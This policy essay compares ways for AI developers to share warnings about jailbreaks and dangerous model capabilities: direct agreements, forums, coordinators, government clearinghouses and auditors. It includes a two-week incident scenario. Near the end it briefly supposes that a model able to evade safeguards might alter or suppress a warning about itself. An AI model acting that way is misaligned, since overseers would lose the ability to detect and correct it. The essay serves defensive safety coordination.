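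An industry forum could connect all its members at once if it kept engineers and lawyers on call. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that its members could use, but it has not described an on-call group. Other industries, such as banking, use an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's cyber director. More than six months later, a senior official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

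Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, were still recommending such a center in July. They consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information sharing second among the security priorities they considered. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests that the members be five large AI developers, four cloud operators and four national security agencies. It also proposes that the Department of Homeland Security declare a safe harbor for sharing attacks on machine learning, although a department's declaration would not stop a customer from suing. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* recommends using existing centers instead. IT-ISAC is one of those centers, so it has an interest in that recommendation, but an existing center would not have to spend its first year hiring staff and writing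 rules.

An independent coordinator would receive reports and pass on to each company only what it needs. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a center that would send each report of an AI flaw to everyone affected. Part of this now exists in FLARE-AI, an online system that opened in July 2026. Anyone can use its form to send a report to CERT/CC, the coordinator for software flaws. CERT/CC experts review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) admit in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports at launch.

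*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a coordinator that would also grade each jailbreak's severity, notify all affected developers and the government at the same time, and later publish how long each developer took to fix the problem. This proposal and FLARE-AI mainly serve outside researchers. A developer reporting on its own unreleased model has much more to lose from a leak, so it would want stronger protection than a web form.

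A government body could convene the developers instead. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a federal clearinghouse that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies able to respond. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts the idea and proposes assigning responsibility for each kind of response before any incident. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where developers and intelligence agencies could exchange classified information, starting with biological risks.

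The government already runs a narrower clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which opened in July 2026. The Treasury, the Department of War and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) use it to collect and check software flaws found by AI models and to help companies repair them (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). Participation is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. Experts consulted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Because Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, it is poorly suited to sharing news that a model has learned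 to do something dangerous.

A common auditor would test every developer's models, and its findings would trigger action. CAISI comes closest to this design. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements to test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, now SpaceXAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But the testing is voluntary, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that CAISI has no enforcement mandate, so a bad result does not oblige anyone to stop. In Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, contracts with each developer would give the auditor the power to make them stop.

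### How the designs compare

No developer has publicly used any of these designs in a capability emergency, so the ratings below are judgments based on how each would work.

| Design | Speed | Confidentiality | Legal cover | Coverage | Resistance to misuse | Power to secure action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct agreements | Minutes to hours | High, since two teams know | Fair for technical warnings | Poor; only firms that already trust each other | Fair; no outsider keeps the talk on safety | Only what the contract provides |
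| Industry forum with on-call group | Hours | Fair; every member may hear | Fair, with shared terms and lawyers | Members only | Fair; may favor its members | Weak; it can expel a member |
| Independent coordinator | Hours if staffed at night, otherwise days | High between rivals, but its archive is a target for thieves | Fairly good for warnings | Best; can reach small, open-weight and perhaps Chinese developers | Good if its rules and funding are public | Weak; it can set a date for publication |
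| Government body | Hours for a call, weeks if officials restrict the information | Good against outsiders, but the state learns the secret | Good for obeying an order, limited for talks between rivals | Wide at home, poor in China | Poor without limits on how officials use reports | Strongest if a law provides it |
| Common auditor | Hours if already inside, otherwise weeks | High between rivals, but the auditor knows everything | Uncertain if one firm's result stops another | Only firms that sign up | Good if its tests leave little to discretion | Strong over those firms |

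The independent coordinator looks best for warnings. It can notify a startup as easily as a large company and forward a test without revealing who sent it, though recipients might guess because there are so few frontier developers. Its main difficulty would be keeping enough experts available. In July, participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which catalogs software flaws, said AI was already increasing the work of sorting and checking reports. A warning about a capability jump could easily wait behind routine reports unless the coordinator handled urgent cases separately.

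Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, especially need early notice because they cannot withdraw a model after publishing it. A forum that admits only the largest companies would tend to miss smaller open-weight developers.

Chinese developers are harder to reach. Hersman points out that passing on findings that fall under export controls can expose an American developer to criminal liability, which makes silence the safer choice. A coordinator could send Chinese developers a recommended precaution without the finding behind it. It would also help if the coordinator were visibly separate from the American government. CERT/CC is only partly separate, because CISA uses CERT/CC's platform as the main tool for its own disclosures.

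Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place. That is a serious problem for a coordinated pause. But a warning requires no concession from its recipient, so Chinese developers might accept one even if they rejected every proposal to slow down.

Developers could combine several designs. Pairs of safety teams could sign identical agreements now and later let a coordinator use the same terms to reach everyone else. An auditor could confirm a finding that rivals doubted. If a developer ignored a confirmed danger, only a government with legal authority could make it stop, unless the developer had already agreed to obey the auditor.

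### The working parts

Every design depends on people who respond quickly. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a report of a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, to SpaceXAI's safety address and received only an automated reply. Each developer therefore needs named contacts on duty at all hours with authority to speak for the company, not just a shared mailbox.

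Each company would benefit from having two emergency contacts. Suppose a warning has to reach five companies within an hour, and each contact answers in time 90% of the time. With one contact per company, the chance that all five companies answer is 0.9^5, or 59%. With two, a company fails to answer only if both contacts miss the call, which happens 1% of the time if their absences are unrelated. The chance of reaching all five then rises to 0.99^5, or 95%. The two contacts should be in different time zones so that they are less likely to be asleep at the same time.

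Contacts also need authority to act on what they hear. Gekker and colleagues list steps an AI provider might have to take in an emergency, including cutting off access to a model, freezing further training by customers, and returning to an earlier version known to be safe. If the person on duty has to find a vice president before taking any of these steps, the delay wastes the time gained by an early warning.

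Lawyers should approve message templates beforehand. A first message might read, "Safeguard X may be unreliable. Please put a team on standby. We will send a test within 24 hours." The template has blanks for the safeguard and the time but none for a model's size, price or release date, so a tired engineer is less likely to disclose those details.

The lawyers also have to review contracts the company has already signed. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers who find certain jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the confidentiality terms do not clearly let anyone pass a jailbreak on to other developers whose models it affects. By contrast, Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks explicitly leaves researchers free to tell other affected companies.

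Warnings should come in tiers of detail, so that a team can send the least revealing version while it decides whether to send more. An alert would name the safeguard and recommend a precaution. A test would let the recipient check its own models. A description of the method would go only to the engineers building a fix, and only a neutral tester would get access to the model itself. Intelligence agencies similarly use a "tear line" to separate the part of a document they can share more widely. A common severity scale would also save time. Anthropic has published one for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

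A separate team should handle anything more revealing than an alert. Companies planning a merger use such "clean teams" to study a competitor's confidential data without showing it to the people who set prices. In an AI company, team members would have to stay away from the development of new models, perhaps for six months if the firm is thought to be three months behind. This is a burden when good researchers are scarce, and a small developer may have nobody to spare. The separation is also imperfect, because researchers elsewhere in the company may work out why the team has asked for a major change to a safeguard.

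Each company should keep a record of what it sent, to whom, when and why. Plaintiffs could demand the record in a lawsuit, but it would be better evidence than two engineers' memories of a phone call. Records can also protect a company that receives a warning. If it stores a dated copy of its own research notes before opening the warning, it can later show which ideas it already had.

Secrecy about the details in a warning also needs an end date, even if the capability has no patch. A 14-day limit would force the participants to publish something or justify an extension. They should also agree in advance on who can end the secrecy early after a leak, which the participants in the PHP response had failed to do.

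Finally, the companies have to practice. The Frontier Model Forum says organizations respond better if they write playbooks and test their procedures before an incident. A useful drill would begin without notice on a weekend and measure how long each company took to acknowledge the message, run a harmless test and restrict a model. Some drills should turn out to be false alarms, because participants also need to practice standing down.

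### The first two weeks

Suppose developer A is testing an unreleased model on a Friday evening and finds a capability that defeats a safeguard. Its rivals B and C use the same safeguard, and A thinks they are about three months behind. A has a direct agreement with B but not with C. A smaller company, D, also uses the safeguard and plans to publish the weights of its next model on day 10. Nobody outside D knows how capable that model is.

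| Design | 2 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct agreements | A calls B but has no terms for calling C | B receives the test | A and B can start a joint fix; D has heard nothing | Two companies may disagree about ending secrecy, with nobody to decide |
| Industry forum | One alert reaches B and C | Both receive the test on the same terms | Members' engineers can work together; D is outside | Members can settle the end date unless they need a unanimous vote |
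| Independent coordinator | It logs the report but may lack an expert at night | It forwards the test without naming A | It can warn D and foreign developers | A fixed deadline prevents endless secrecy |
| Government body | A duty officer takes the call | Officials can compare reports, or may restrict sharing | Officials can ask D to wait | They can order a delay only if a law allows it |
| Common auditor | It can help only if it already has access | It repeats A's test | It confirms results at B and C without exchanging secrets | It checks the fix and any promised restrictions |

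**At 2 hours**, A does not yet know whether the result is real. It limits access to the model, saves the test records and asks a second team to repeat the experiment. It should probably alert its rivals, B and C, before the second team finishes, because an alert reveals very little and a false one would take up only part of their weekend. Waiting for certainty would be worse for them if the danger were real.

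**At 24 hours**, the second team has repeated the result, and A must decide whether to send the test. Its executives may object that sharing it will help B and C catch up. How much that matters depends on how long the safeguard takes to replace.

Suppose a replacement safeguard takes 60 days to develop. If A says nothing, B reaches the capability on day 90, discovers the problem then, and has no reliable safeguard until day 150. If A sends the test on day 1, B can have the replacement ready on day 61, 29 days before it reaches the capability. Now suppose the warning also speeds up B's research by 40 days, so that B reaches the capability on day 50. B would then lack a working safeguard for 11 days instead of 60. The public is still better off by this measure, although A has lost 40 days of its lead.

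But if nobody can build a replacement, sharing full details would help B reach the dangerous capability sooner, with nothing to protect against it. A should then send only the alert and its recommended precaution until someone has a plausible fix. Tiers of detail allow this, whereas a rule that developers must share everything would not.

A must also decide within the first day whether to tell the government. Officials might know of a similar report from another company, and they could help protect people who have never heard of A. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives an example in which a developer reports a leap in hacking ability partway through training. Federal agencies confirm it and use the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country's model reaches a similar level and does little damage. Defenders in that example have a year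 to prepare, but A expects its rivals to catch up in three months.

A has reasons to hesitate. On June 12, 2026, the government made Anthropic take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on June 30, after 18 days, which is longer than this whole scenario. Hersman describes a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adds that companies fear leaks from agencies with weaker security, and that a developer could face legal trouble if its model had worked out classified information by itself.

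Hersman would bar officials from using shared threat data to punish the company that supplied it. This would make reporting safer, but the protection should cover only the report, leaving regulators free to act on evidence they find elsewhere. Otherwise, a developer that had broken the law could escape the consequences by reporting its own conduct.

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government clearinghouses in general expand state control and fail to deliver useful information in time, and it calls the legal barriers to sharing between companies a myth. The complaint about speed has some support, given how long officials spent discussing an AI center. The legal claim goes too far for this case, because the agencies' long-standing assurances concern cybersecurity and A's finding may not qualify. A could sensibly tell the government and its rivals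 separately, so that a delay in Washington does not hold up the warning.

**At 72 hours**, tests have found early signs of the capability in B's newest model but not in C's. B restricts access to its model, and C carries on but tests more often. Each makes this decision alone, which keeps the legal risk low. A, B and C also assign engineers from their separate teams to work on a new safeguard. An auditor would be most useful here if A doubted C's result, because the auditor could repeat the test without showing A anything else about C's model.

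The companies also have to decide whether to tell D, which will publish its model in a week. Under a direct agreement or a members' forum, D may hear nothing before then. The best argument against a small group is that its members learn of dangers first and can prepare their products, while outsiders look careless when the news breaks. Over time, customers might choose companies simply because they belong to the group.

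A club can reduce this advantage by separating membership from the right to receive a warning. Any developer that uses the affected safeguard and can keep a secret for two weeks should receive warnings, whether or not it pays a fee. Gekker and colleagues want such bodies to prevent free riding, which makes sense for staff costs and shared research. It makes less sense for warnings, since the public benefits when a company that has paid nothing fixes a dangerous flaw. Aspen Digital argues that early access to advanced models should follow public rules, including on eligibility. Similar rules for warnings would let D find out before an emergency how to qualify.

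If D receives the alert and the test, it can check its model before publishing it. If the model has the capability, D may decide to wait. But D could suspect that its larger rivals are trying to delay a cheap competitor. It would have better reason to believe a coordinator with no model to sell than to believe A.

**At 14 days**, the agreed period of secrecy ends. If the new safeguard takes 60 days to build, it is still far from ready, so the companies should not publish the method. They could publish a general precaution and set a new date for the rest. A has to decide whether to release its model with tighter limits on its use or hold it back. If A, B and C want to make that decision together, the discussion moves from the safety teams to the lawyers, and under the bill before Congress the companies would have to notify the Justice Department first.

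Suppose C's model has meanwhile developed the capability and C refuses to restrict it. The forum can expel C, but C would then stop hearing about new dangers and might become more dangerous. The coordinator can publish a warning, but that would also inform attackers. An auditor could require C to stop only if C had signed a contract allowing this. The government could ask C to stop, or order it to if it had the power. Most of the designs can get information to C within three days, but at present none can reliably make C act on it.

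### If AI speeds up the research

All of this assumes that B and C need much longer to reach the capability (three months) than the first period of secrecy lasts (two weeks). If AI systems made their research three times as fast, they would need only 30 days, and the secrecy would cover almost half of that time. If research were seven times as fast, they would reach the capability in about 13 days, before the first period ended. A response group that needed three days to agree on anything would then use nearly a quarter of its time on one decision.

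The companies could automate some steps. A developer might run every incoming test on its newest model without waiting for an engineer, in a closed environment where a faulty or malicious test could do no harm. It could also decide in advance that a positive result would restrict the model unless an authorized person canceled the restriction. But a false warning could then shut down a competitor's product, so each message would need a digital signature to prove who sent it. Developers should also keep the model under investigation away from the system that handles warnings, since a model that could evade a safeguard might alter or suppress a message about itself.

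People still have to decide whether to tell D, trust an official or publish a method, and those decisions took up much of the two weeks. Slowing the research would give them more time to decide. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones is as long as this scenario. If A waited for a similar period, its new model could not speed up A's own research while the group was deciding what to do. B and C would need to wait too, or their models could shorten the three months on which the timetable depends.
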